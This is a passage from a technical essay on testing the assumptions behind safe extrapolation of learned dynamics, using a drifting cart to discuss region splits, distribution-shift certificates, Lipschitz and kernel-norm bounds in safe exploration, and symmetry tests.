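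The standard Chow test assumes independent errors with the same variance in both regions. The correlated sensor errors described earlier would raise the standard error of the average gap from 0.019 to about 0.032, so the analyst should again resample whole trips.

### Why a random split does not test extrapolation

A common way to check a model is to fit it to a random part of the data and measure its error on the rest. For the cart, a random split would put 400 readings in each half. Both halves would cover the full range from -2 to 6, so almost every held-out reading would have a training reading within a few hundredths of a unit.

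Suppose the drift contains the smallest x² term that the average-error test detects with 80% power. After a random split, the curve affects both halves equally, so the average prediction error is zero apart from noise. The typical size of an error rises from 0.100 to 0.101, which is less than it varies by chance with 400 held-out readings. A Chow test on the two random halves wouldn't help either, because the best-fitting line is the same in both.

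Ecologists have met this problem when predicting whole maps from clustered measurements. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a study of global maps that estimated R², the share of variation a model explains, using both random splits and splits by region. The estimate fell from 0.46 with random splits to 0.19 with regional splits for the abundance of nematode worms, and from 0.62 to 0.30 for a leaf measurement.

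A regional split overstates the error when measurements are spread at random over the area to be mapped, because it tests harder predictions than the map requires. If the operators only wanted the drift at untried positions between -2 and 6, a random split would be the right check.

### Where to cut, and how far apart

Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend choosing the split so that the distances from held-out points to training points match the distances in the real prediction. Position 9 is 3 units beyond the nearest reading. With a cut at 2, the held-out readings are 0 to 4 units from the fitted stretch, with an average of 2. The analyst can raise the average to 3 by fitting on -2 to 2, discarding the readings between 2 and 4, and predicting those between 4 and 6.

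Discarding 200 readings raises the standard error from 0.019 to 0.023. But the matched split is also more powerful in this case, because the effect of a change of slope at 2 now accumulates over a greater distance, which lowers the smallest detectable change from 0.026 to 0.022.

The best place to cut depends on where the violation starts. If the slope changes at 4, a single cut at 2 mixes affected readings with unaffected ones. To detect the change, the average-error test then needs the drift at 9 to be about 0.38 above the prediction. Fitting on -2 to 4 and predicting 4 to 6 lowers this to 0.13. The analyst can use several cuts if they are all named in advance and the 5% is divided among them. None of them will detect a bend that starts just before 6, because few readings lie beyond it.

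With more than one state variable, the cut should follow the direction in which the safety argument relies on extrapolation. If the operators want to know about heavier loads rather than new positions, the analyst should fit on light loads and predict heavy ones. *Skaling* (2026) does this for scaling laws, formulas that predict an AI model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. It holds out separate sets for larger models, for more data, and for both together, plus a random set from inside the fitted range. It reports percentage errors for all four sets but R² only for the random one. R² divides by the variation among the held-out outcomes, and the extrapolation sets are too small and narrow to give a stable R².

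Testing value functions this way takes more care than testing drift, because a return includes later rewards. A return that starts at 1.9 with the cart moving right includes rewards from beyond 2, so information from the held-out stretch leaks into the fit. When γ is 0.9 and the cart moves 0.1 per step, the gap would have to be 4.4 units wide to reduce the weight on those rewards below 1%. That is over half the visited region, so region splits work better for single-step quantities such as drift, rewards and next states.

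### What a pass says about position 9

Suppose the matched split gives an average error of zero. The 90% confidence interval for the true error is then about ±0.04, well within the 0.1 margin between the predicted drift at 9 and the danger limit. The analyst can report that a line fitted to 4 units of track predicted the average drift about 3 units further on to within 0.04.

That supports the prediction at 9 only if the track from 6 to 9 resembles the track from 2 to 6 in whatever causes the drift. We'd have reason to expect this if the rails and wheels were similar, but reason to doubt it if there were a loose joint at 7. The readings can't show whether the two stretches are alike, since a track that steepens only beyond 6 would pass the same test.

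Linnenbrink and colleagues compared ways of splitting the data in a simulation of forest biomass in the Amazon, where they knew the true value everywhere. They trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning model, on 28 predictors such as climate and satellite measurements, and repeated this 100 times for each of four sampling patterns. Splits matched to the prediction distance gave reliable error estimates for three patterns. In the fourth, all the measurements came from outside the area to be predicted, and even matched and regional splits underestimated the model's error.

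They suggest limiting predictions to an "area of applicability", where the predictors differ from the training data no more than the held-out predictors did. This is a sensible minimum, and it is stricter than it sounds for a model checked by random splits, because the held-out points are so close to the training points. But it compares only the distance between inputs, so position 9 falls within the area because the matched split included readings up to 4 units from the fitted stretch.

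### How a small average error can grow

A region split measures the error in a particular place, whereas most accuracy figures average over all the data and can hide a large error in a rarely visited stretch. Suppose the cart spends 1% of its time on a short stretch just before 6 under the old policy, and would spend all its time there under a new one. The density ratio there, which is the new policy's visit frequency divided by the old one's, is then 100.

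Suppose also that the analyst is choosing between two curves. The first is wrong by 0.01 everywhere, and the second is exactly right on most of the track but wrong by 0.099 on the short stretch. Their mean squared errors over the old policy's visits are 0.0001 and 0.000098, so with enough data, least squares picks the second curve. Under the new policy, the second curve's error is 0.099, about ten times the first curve's.

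*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) calls this misspecification amplification. It assumes that some function in the class is within ε of the truth at every point and that the density ratio is at most C, and proves that least squares can still have a mean squared error of about Cε² under the new distribution, however much data there is. More data reduces the error due to noise but doesn't stop least squares from selecting the wrong curve.

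Their repair, disagreement-based regression, compares functions only where they differ substantially. For each candidate f, it finds the rival g that makes f look worst on

mean of W(x) × [(f(x) - y)² - (g(x) - y)²],

where W(x) is 1 if f and g differ by at least a threshold τ at x, and 0 otherwise. It then chooses the f whose worst comparison is least bad. With τ = 3ε = 0.03, the two curves for the cart differ by only 0.01 on most of the track, so those readings no longer count. On the short stretch they differ by at least 0.089, and there the curve that is wrong by 0.01 wins easily.

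With unlimited data, the method's mean squared error under the new distribution is at most 17ε² for any C, so the typical error is at most about 4ε. Limited data adds a noise term proportional to C/n, as it does for least squares. In reinforcement learning, Amortila and colleagues use the method to fit Bellman backups from fixed data. The resulting policy avoids amplification if the class can approximate every backup to within ε at every point and the density ratio is bounded for every policy under consideration.

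The result doesn't extend to position 9, where the cart has no readings and C is infinite. It also assumes that one function in the class is nearly right everywhere, a structural assumption that is itself untested. If the analyst knows only that the average error over the data is small, no method that must choose a function from the class can always avoid amplification. The optimisation also doesn't appear to be computationally tractable, so for now the result is more useful as a warning about averages than as a tool.

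An older fix weights each record by the density ratio, so that the fit concentrates on places the new policy will visit. In simulations with a misspecified model, *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) found that this performed poorly under the stronger shift, because large weights made the estimates much noisier. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) proves that a family of kernel methods with capped weights still converges under misspecification. Both approaches only reweight existing records, so neither can correct for places with no records.

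In *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification*, Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2023) choose the dynamics model and the policy together, because a model used to evaluate one policy has to be accurate only where that policy goes. They assume the largest possible error at state-action pairs whose density ratio exceeds a cut-off. The error bound therefore includes the product of γ/(1 - γ), the largest possible value and the share of time that the model expects the policy to spend at those pairs. With γ = 0.9 and a cut-off of 6, if that share is more than a ninth, the bound exceeds the largest possible value and is uninformative.

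### Testable learning with distribution shift

A region split tests whether a model fitted in one region predicts outcomes in another, so it needs outcomes from both. At position 9, the analyst knows the input (the position) but not the outcome (the drift). In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) ask what an algorithm can guarantee in that situation if it may refuse to answer.

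The algorithm receives labelled examples from a training distribution, meaning inputs with their outcomes, and unlabelled inputs from a new distribution. It also receives a class of functions that it may assume contains the truth. It either rejects, or accepts and returns a classifier. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, the classifier's error rate on the new distribution is at most ε.
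- Completeness: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the algorithm accepts.

Completeness rules out an algorithm that always refuses. The new inputs may come from any distribution. Some earlier methods also allowed this, but they relied on a step that can be intractable even for simple classes. Klivans and colleagues give efficient algorithms for several standard classes if the training inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve.

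One algorithm that meets these conditions finds all the functions in the class that fit the training data, and rejects if they disagree on too many of the new inputs. Suppose there is no noise, the outcome is whether the drift exceeds 0.5, and the class contains every rule of the form "no below some position, yes above it". In the cart's records, the outcome switches from "no" to "yes" at position 5. Every rule that fits these records gives "yes" at 9, so the algorithm accepts.

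The operators want to know whether the drift exceeds 1.0. It doesn't in any of the records, so the switch from "no" to "yes" could be anywhere beyond 6. A rule that switches at 7 and one that switches at 9.5 both fit the data but disagree about 9, so the algorithm rejects. If the analyst had instead assumed that the drift itself is a straight line, the same readings would have determined the answer. The result depends on the assumed class at least as much as on the data.

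The algorithm needs unlabelled inputs from the region the new policy will visit so that it can check for disagreement there. For the cart, the analyst can list the positions from 6 to 9, but if a robot's states are camera images, somebody would have to record images in the new place.

When no function in the class is exactly right, the guarantee depends on λ, the smallest total error that a single function can achieve across the training and new distributions. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of λ. On the track that steepens beyond 6, no line fits both sides well, so λ is large. The inputs are the same on both tracks, so an algorithm that accepts on one would accept on the other. On the steepening track, its guarantee would still be true but would allow a large error. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning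 with Distribution Shift*, notes that λ generally can't be estimated without outcomes from the new distribution. A certificate of this kind therefore accounts for the change in inputs but doesn't test whether one function fits both distributions well.

### What work in 2025 and 2026 added

The original framework covers yes-or-no outcomes. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends it to numerical outcomes such as drift. If the algorithm accepts, the root-mean-square error on the new distribution is at most the best training error in the class, plus λ, plus ε. This guarantee requires a limit on how extreme the outcomes can be, which is itself an assumption about unvisited states. The test compares averages of products of features in the two sets of inputs. With the single feature x, the average of x² is 9.3 for the cart's readings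 and 57 for positions spread evenly between 6 and 9, so the test would reject.

Rejecting the whole set of new inputs is wasteful if only some of them are unfamiliar. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster algorithm that abstains on individual inputs. It repeatedly looks for a polynomial that, combined with the classifier's answers, is much larger on the new inputs than on the training inputs, and discards the inputs that make it large. (The name refers to Chow parameters, which are unrelated to the Chow test.) The user chooses η, the largest share of training inputs that the filter may discard. The error bound on the accepted inputs divides the misfit on the training data by η, so with η at 5%, the bound multiplies that misfit by 20. A variant that accepts or rejects the whole set can also tolerate small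 shifts.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that the two kinds of refusal are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor in running time, if the training inputs can have any distribution. Efficient algorithms therefore need assumptions about the training inputs even for simple classes, unless widely held beliefs about computational hardness are false. For linear classifiers, the difficulty disappears if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their outcomes, which an agent restricted to its own records can't do.

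Stavropoulos tightens the guarantee by changing what the algorithm checks. For every function f in the class, the rate at which the classifier disagrees with f on the new inputs must be at most f's error rate on the training data plus ε. The algorithm can check this without any new outcomes. The error is at most λ + ε, whereas the earlier bound also added the best training error. If the same rule is best in both places and is wrong 5% of the time in each, λ is 10%, and the bound falls from 15% to 10%, plus ε in both cases.

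*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to sequences of decisions. An agent imitates an expert and checks itself against a small set of "validators", other policies that match all the expert's recorded actions. It stops the first time a validator would act differently. If the expert's policy belongs to a known class, the paper guarantees limits on how often the agent stops in the familiar environment and how much worse than the expert it does in the new one before stopping. For a class of 1,000 deterministic policies, the paper's bound calls for about a million recorded runs from each environment to hold both quantities to 10% (the second as a share of the largest possible loss) with 95% confidence. The runs from the new environment need only show the states, but they must come from the expert acting there, so in the cart example somebody would already have to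 have driven the cart to 9.

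## Testing a smoothness bound

Certificates for a new region require inputs or whole runs recorded there, but a Lipschitz bound requires only a value for its constant. As before, a constant of 0.1 limits the cart's drift at 9 to 0.9, but 0.15 would allow 1.05 and remove the guarantee. The drift at 6 is 0.6 and can rise by at most 0.4 over the 3 units to 9, so the guarantee holds only for constants up to 0.4/3, or about 0.133.

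Sensor noise lowers that figure, because the analyst doesn't know the drift at 6 exactly and, without assuming linearity, can't use the whole line to estimate it. The 80 readings between 5.2 and 6 average about 0.56, with a standard error of 0.011. Their positions are on average 3.4 units from 9, so a one-sided 95% upper limit for the drift at 9 is 0.56 + 0.018 + 3.4L. This stays below 1.0 only if L is at most about 0.124. The operators therefore need to know that the drift never changes as much as 25% faster than it appears to.

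### Refuting a constant

Suppose that no sensor error is larger than E. Two readings refute a constant L if

|yᵢ - yⱼ| > L × distance(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 2E,

because the errors can account for at most 2E of the difference. Normally distributed errors have no strict limit, but there is a 95% chance that all 800 of the cart's errors lie within 0.4. With E = 0.4, the test has a size of at most 5% however many pairs the analyst checks. Unfortunately, the allowance of 0.8 is then as large as the whole change in drift between -2 and 6, so single pairs can refute very little.

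Averaging makes the test much more precise. The slope of a least-squares line is a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of readings, so its expected value can't exceed the true constant L. For the cart, the slope's standard error is 0.0015. If the estimated slope is 0.1, the analyst can reject every value of L below 0.0975, the 95% lower confidence limit.

A single line can miss a short steep stretch. To look for one, the analyst can divide the visited region into equal stretches, fit a line to each, and test whether any of them rises faster than 0.1 per unit, sharing the 5% among them. The smallest slope that this detects with 80% power, if the steep part coincides with one of the stretches, is:

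| Length of each stretch | Number of stretches | Smallest detectable slope |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 4.6 |

A slope of 0.133 between 6 and 9 would bring the drift to the danger limit. The test has less than 80% power to detect a slope that steep over two units of track that the cart has already visited.

### Why the largest observed slope is not an upper limit

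Without noise, the steepest slope between any two readings never exceeds the true L, but as an estimate of L it can be far too low. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) considers the worst case, in which the function reaches its steepest slope at a single point. A good estimate then needs two samples close to that point, on opposite sides of it and roughly in line with the steepest direction. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/δ^(2d-1), where δ sets the tolerated error and d is the number of input variables. Halving δ doubles the number with one variable and multiplies it by 128 with four. This result also assumes samples spread at random over the whole domain, which the cart's policy doesn't provide.

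Noise creates the opposite problem by making the measured slopes too steep. The cart's neighbouring readings are 0.01 apart and their errors typically differ by about 0.14, so the slopes between neighbours are typically around 14. The steepest is usually about 47, although the true slope is 0.1. More data make this worse because the readings are closer together. With 8,000 readings, neighbours are 0.001 apart and the steepest slope is usually above 500.

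If the analyst knows a limit E on the noise, subtracting 2E from each difference removes the upward bias. The LACKI rule, analysed in *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023), uses the smallest constant consistent with the data and updates it as new data arrive. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) extends this kind of estimate to noise in the inputs as well as the outputs. The corrected estimate is a lower limit again, though. With E = 0.4, it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the cart's true constant.

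The 2020 paper argues that enough data bring the estimate close to the true constant. Its supporting theorem bounds how often the fitted limit is violated, not by how much. With at least (1/ε) ln(1/δ) samples, there is a probability above 1 - δ that the share of further samples from the same distribution that violate the limit is below ε. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that takes 300 samples. But a Lipschitz constant has to hold everywhere, and the slope in a region that makes up less than 1% of the samples can exceed the estimate by any amount.

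*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that unless every possible input has been sampled, the data can give a lower confidence limit for the constant but not an upper one. It suggests using the lower limit as an estimate and, for a more cautious value, reducing the confidence level until the limit probably exceeds the true constant. For the cart's average slope, reducing the confidence level from 95% to 10% raises the limit from 0.0975 to 0.102. The higher limit allows for noise in the average slope, but not for places where the slope is much steeper than the average.

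The same asymmetry affects many other properties. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, gives the example of counting the peaks of a probability distribution. Data can support the claim that there are at least three peaks, but never that there are at most three, because a distribution with many extra tiny peaks would produce almost the same data. Donoho's procedure reports the smallest number of peaks among all distributions reasonably close to the data. Applied to the cart, it would report the smallest Lipschitz constant of any curve that fits the readings, but there is no finite upper bound to report because curves with arbitrarily large constants also fit.

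### A bump that the readings can't rule out

Suppose the drift is 0.1x plus a triangular bump, 0.02 wide and 0.05 high, somewhere between -2 and 6. The bump rises by 0.05 over 0.01 units, so its slope is 5, fifty times the assumed constant. About two of the 800 readings fall within the bump, and it changes each by at most half the typical sensor error.

Even an analyst who knew this bump's exact location and shape would detect it at most 13% of the time with a test of size 5%. To reach 80% power, the cart would need about 74 readings under the bump, or 30,000 in total. A bump a tenth as wide and a tenth as high has the same slope but would require a thousand times as many total readings. Whatever the number of readings, some bump of slope 5 is too small to detect, so the data can't confirm the constant even inside the visited region.

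The bump is harmless where it is, but it matters because the safety argument also relies on a constant of 0.1 beyond position 6. With a slope of 5, the drift could use up the 0.1 margin remaining at position 9 within 0.02 units of track.

The data also can't confirm a weaker bound that tolerates small bumps. If the operators assumed that the drift at any two points differs by at most 0.1 times their distance, plus 0.05, the limit at 9 would be 0.95, which is still safe. But a spike one unit high would break this bound, and it could fit between two neighbouring readings without affecting either.

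*Functions with average smoothness* (2020) replaces the worst-case constant with an average one, because a single pair of points can make the worst-case constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly flat everywhere else. An average is sensible when predictions only need to be accurate most of the time, but a danger limit that applies at every position needs the worst-case constant.

### Theorems on unknown smoothness

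The bump is a simple case of a well-studied problem in statistics. In *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, Low (1997) studies confidence intervals for an unknown function's value at one point, when the analyst knows only that one of the function's derivatives is at most M. If it is the first derivative, M is a Lipschitz constant, and the best intervals have length proportional to (M/n)^(1/3) for n observations. Low proves the results for probability densities and notes that a very similar analysis covers regression, which is the setting for the cart's readings.

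Low proves that using the data to shorten an interval based on M can reduce its length by at most a constant factor, even if the function is much smoother than M requires. This holds for any interval that keeps its stated coverage for every function M allows. The proof adds a small bump to the smooth function, making it as steep as M allows, but the bump is low and narrow enough that the data hardly change. The interval must usually contain the true value with or without the bump, so it must be at least about as long as the bump is high.

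If the cart's analyst allows for a constant of 5 instead of 0.1, which is 50 times as large, intervals for the drift inside the visited region become about 3.7 times as long (the cube root of 50), even if the drift is a straight line. Outside that region the intervals widen much more, because the allowance for the 3 units between 6 and 9 rises from 0.3 to 15.

Later work asked which functions cause the trouble. It concerns confidence bands, which cover a whole curve at once, and Hölder smoothness, a family of conditions of the form

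|f(x) - f(x′)| ≤ B × distance(x, x′)^t.

This is the Lipschitz condition when t = 1, and smaller values of t allow rougher functions. An *adaptive* band narrows as fast as the function's actual smoothness permits. An *honest* band reaches its stated coverage for all functions in the class at the same sample size. Low's results imply that no band can be both adaptive and honest over the full class.

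For two degrees of smoothness, Hoffmann and Nickl (2011) show in *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* that a band can be honest and adaptive if and only if the class excludes rough functions that lie too close to a smooth one. The required gap is of order (log n/n)^(r/(2r+1)), where r is the rougher degree. This is also the smallest gap at which a test can reliably tell rough functions from smooth ones, so the analyst can benefit from smoothness only when a test could establish it.

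The proof turns a confidence band into a test. If the true curve is smooth, an adaptive band is too narrow to include a bumped version of it. If the true curve has a bump, an honest band usually includes that curve. Checking which bumped curves lie inside the band would therefore reveal bumps too small for any test to find. A bump is harder to find when it could be in many places, because chance produces something similar in at least one of them.

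For the cart, a search of the whole visited region has 80% power against a bump of slope 5 only if the bump is at least about 0.23 high and 0.09 wide. Adopting Hoffmann and Nickl's condition would mean assuming, roughly, that any bump this steep is at least that high. The readings can't support that assumption, because the bumps it rules out are too small for the search to detect reliably.

Hoffmann and Nickl also show that the size limit B, the closest counterpart to the cart's unknown L, can't be reliably estimated without further assumptions, even when the analyst knows the degree of smoothness. They construct a band that eventually covers every fixed function in the full class, but the number of observations needed depends on the unknown function, so an analyst with 800 readings can't know whether that is enough.

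### Conditions that make smoothness measurable

Giné and Nickl (2010), in *Confidence bands in density estimation*, restore honest adaptive bands by requiring the function to be about equally irregular at coarse and fine scales, a condition called self-similarity. Let K_j(f) be a version of f smoothed over distances of about 2⁻ʲ. The condition is that, for every j from some starting value onwards,

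b₁2^(-jt) ≤ largest gap between K_j(f) and f ≤ b₂2^(-jt).

The upper limit generally follows from the function's smoothness, but the lower limit is the extra assumption. It ensures that the function's roughness appears at scales coarse enough to measure, so the analyst can infer how the function behaves at finer scales.

Giné and Nickl prove that the functions they exclude are negligible in a topological sense. Hoffmann and Nickl add that a function drawn at random from a natural prior distribution almost never falls in the excluded set. This is only partly reassuring, because their prior scatters irregularities independently over every position and scale. A function that is smooth except in one place, like a rail with one loose joint, is not much like a draw from that prior.

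The condition also replaces one unknown constant with another, the strength of the self-similarity. *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity* (2018) proves that the analyst has to specify this strength, and that the choice affects the band however large the sample. Giné and Nickl themselves advise against using their bands in practice without a thorough study of how they perform in finite samples.

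Knowing a function's shape can work better. Low notes that confidence intervals can adapt to an unknown degree of smoothness if the function always increases. If the cart's drift never falls as x rises, its value between two positions must lie between its values at those positions, which rules out both the bump and the spike. Beyond 6, however, this gives only a lower limit, which is 0.6 for the drift at 9. An upper limit requires another assumption. If the drift also never steepens as x rises, for example, the drift at 9 is at most 0.9. Engineers may have physical reasons to believe that, but the readings can't establish it beyond 6.

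### Norm bounds and Lipschitz bounds in safe exploration

Researchers in safe exploration face this problem whenever they let a robot try new settings. SafeOpt, a well-known method, searches for the controller settings with the best performance f(x) while avoiding any whose performance is below a threshold h. It starts from settings known to be safe and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each setting an estimate μ(x) of its performance and an uncertainty σ(x). It then treats μ(x) - βσ(x) as a lower limit on performance and uses a Lipschitz constant to extend the safe set to nearby settings.

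The multiplier β depends on how irregular f might be, measured by its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Each kernel K has such a space, built from functions of the form f(x) = Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), whose squared norm is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ).

SafeOpt's guarantee requires a number B that is at least ‖f‖, and β is B plus a term for noise.

A norm bound is stronger than a Lipschitz bound. With the Gaussian kernel used earlier for Bellman residuals, a norm of at most B implies a Lipschitz constant of at most √2·B divided by the bandwidth. But a function can have a Lipschitz constant without having a finite norm. A triangular bump is one example, because every function with finite norm under this kernel is infinitely differentiable. Even the cart's straight line has no finite norm, because the only polynomial in the kernel's function space is zero.

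*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety should not depend on a norm bound. Mathematicians understand the norm well, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to get a numerical upper bound from realistic knowledge of a practical problem. Implementations of SafeOpt have therefore used rules of thumb such as β = 2, which void the guarantee. Choosing a very large bound B doesn't solve the problem, because the method may then be unable to certify any new setting, and users can't easily judge what counts as large.

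Their alternative, LoSBO, leaves the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. A reading y at setting x makes another setting x′ safe if

y - E - L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

If L and E are correct, every setting LoSBO tries is guaranteed to be safe. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a poor model can slow the search but not make it unsafe.

Fiedler and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, with 10,000 runs on each. Final performance is on a scale where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% the best possible value:

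| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

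With B = 2.5, more than an eighth of the runs on one function were unsafe, even though the average looks reassuring. A user with one robot has only one function, and doesn't know whether it is the worst one.

LoSBO had no unsafe runs, but its proof already guarantees this when the Lipschitz constant L is correct. The researchers calculated L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%. They tested SafeOpt with a norm bound B that was too low, but didn't report what happens to LoSBO when L is too low. The experiment therefore shows how well LoSBO explores, but not that users can find a valid L more easily than a valid B.

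The argument for Lipschitz bounds is instead that they are easier to interpret. An engineer may know from a machine's design how quickly its output can change, but hardly anyone has an intuition for an RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues don't recommend estimating L from data when every violation is harmful, because the measurements needed for the estimate would already have to be safe. The same problem arises for the cart beyond 6.

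### Current practice

Safe-exploration research still uses both assumptions. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes a known Lipschitz constant but no norm bound, on the grounds that the constant can be more intuitive to estimate from data. That may be true, but the data give only a lower limit on it. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) assumes a known norm bound and lists work from 2010 to 2025 that does the same.

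Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) also assume a bound B on the norm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, noting that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions. They apply the norm to the difference between the true dynamics and a prior model, such as a simulator. B then measures how wrong the simulator might be, which an engineer may find easier to think about, but someone still has to supply its value.

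A cautious choice of B also requires much more computation in their method. The method draws random models of the dynamics and requires the policy to be safe in all of them. The number of models needed for the guarantee grows roughly as exp(dB²/2), where d is the number of state variables. With one variable, raising B from 2 to 4 multiplies that number by about 400. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer models are enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover so few.

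### Estimating the norm from data

Readings put a lower limit on the norm, as they do on the Lipschitz constant. The standard kernel interpolator has the smallest norm of all the functions in the space that pass through a set of noiseless readings, so the true norm is at least as large. Suppose the cart had two noiseless readings at 4 and 4.01, and the kernel had a bandwidth of 1. If both readings lie on the line 0.1x, the norm is at least 0.4. If the second falls on the peak of the bump instead, the lower limit rises to about 3.6. Without a reading at the peak, the data don't support the higher limit.

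*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) tries to estimate the norm itself, rather than only a lower limit on it, from how quickly the interpolation error falls as the number of points grows. Like self-similarity, this assumes that the pattern at measured scales continues at finer ones.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, use simulation instead. Each time the robot is about to try a new setting, their method estimates the norm as follows:

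1. A neural network makes a first guess from the readings so far. This only adds caution, and the guarantee doesn't depend on its accuracy.
2. A program generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings to within the noise but otherwise vary freely, and calculates the norm of each.
3. It discards the functions with the largest norms. With the settings used in the experiments, it can discard nearly 80.
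4. The estimate is the largest remaining norm, or the network's guess if that is higher.

The proof also keeps the previous estimate whenever the new one is higher, so a user who relied on that rule would never see the estimate rise, even if a new reading revealed a steep stretch.

Tokmak and colleagues prove that, with 99% confidence in the random sample, the estimate is at least as large as the true norm with a probability of at least 90%. After also accounting for sensor noise, they guarantee that every trial is safe with a probability of about 89%. A chance of up to 11% of at least one unsafe trial is high for a robot that could injure someone, though a user can choose stricter settings.

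The method also estimates separate norms for small regions around each reading, partly because functions are often roughest where they become unsafe. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its state by a number a at every step. The state shrinks toward zero if a is 0.9999 and grows without bound if a is 1.0001, so performance changes sharply just past the safe settings. Local norms allow bolder exploration, but when performance can change this sharply, smooth readings on the safe side are weak evidence about what lies just beyond it.

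In a test on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low in only 2 cases. In six simulated control tasks, the method ran no unsafe trials and improved performance every time. On the same tasks, SafeOpt was often unsafe with a small norm bound and mostly explored too little with a large one. On a real Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm that balances a rod, the method improved the controller over 30 trials, none of them unsafe.

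### Can the simulation assumption be tested?

The guarantee assumes that, given the readings so far, the true function's norm and the norms of the simulated functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this puts a prior on the true function and amounts to having access to the process that generated it. They reply that assuming a fixed B also restricts which functions are possible, and that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm. Both points are fair, but the assumption could still be false. The 200 artificial functions were weighted sums of kernels at random centres, much like the simulated ones, so the test shows little about other kinds of function.

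An analyst can test part of the assumption. For the cart, the program could generate random functions from half of the readings and compare them with the other half. The assumption would be in doubt if the held-out readings often fell well outside the range of the simulated functions, or if new readings pushed the lower limit on the norm above almost all of the simulated norms. But neither check would detect a bump too small for the readings to reveal, or a track that steepens beyond 6.

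Testing the probability requires more than one function. If the operators had many tracks of the same make, they could measure some of them thoroughly and count how often the estimate was too low. If it was never too low on 29 independently chosen tracks, they could conclude with 95% confidence that it is too low on fewer than 10% of such tracks. But someone would first have to measure those tracks as far as 9, and the operators would still need a reason to treat their own track as one of the same kind.

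## Testing a symmetry

A smoothness bound gets weaker with distance from the data, but a symmetry can give an exact prediction far from any reading. The nearest reading to -6 is at -2, 4 units away, so a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 allows any drift at -6 from -0.6 to 0.2. If the drift has odd symmetry, it must be -0.6 there, because the drift at 6 is 0.6.

A symmetry g must leave the transition probabilities and rewards unchanged at every state and action, so the analyst can test it by applying g to each recorded transition and checking whether the result agrees with the rest of the data. For the cart, g turns a drift of 0.1 during a right push at 1 into a drift of -0.1 during a left push at -1, which the analyst can compare with the actual readings near -1. The calculations below assume that the drift doesn't depend on the push.

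### What the cart's overlap can reveal

The analyst can use the 400 readings in the overlap, between -2 and 2, by splitting the drift into an odd part and an even part. The even part at x is the average of the drifts at x and -x, and odd symmetry means it is zero everywhere.

The simplest test averages the 400 readings. The positions lie evenly on both sides of zero, so the odd part cancels, leaving the average of the even part. The standard error of this average is 0.1/√400 = 0.005, so a test of size 5% has 80% power to detect a constant offset of 2.8 × 0.005 = 0.014. The test doesn't require the drift to be a straight line.

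An offset that small makes the mirrored predictions wrong by only 0.028. Other violations are small in the overlap and large outside it. A term cx² has an average of 4c/3 between -2 and 2, so the test detects it with 80% power when c is about 0.0105. With that value of c, the drift at 4 is 0.57, so the symmetry predicts -0.57 at -4, but the true drift there is -0.23.

The readings between 2 and 6 would show that the drift curves upwards, but not whether the curve breaks the symmetry. The term 0.0105x|x| is odd, yet it equals 0.0105x² at every positive position. A warp in the rail at -4, within the stretch from -6 to -2 that the operators want to use the symmetry to fill in, would also leave all 800 readings unchanged.

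A rejection also has several possible causes. A sensor that always reads 0.014 too high gives the same data as a track with that offset. The same data also arise if the track is symmetric about a different point from the one tested. If the true middle of the track is at -0.14, the drift is 0.1(x + 0.14), which is odd about -0.14 but not about 0.

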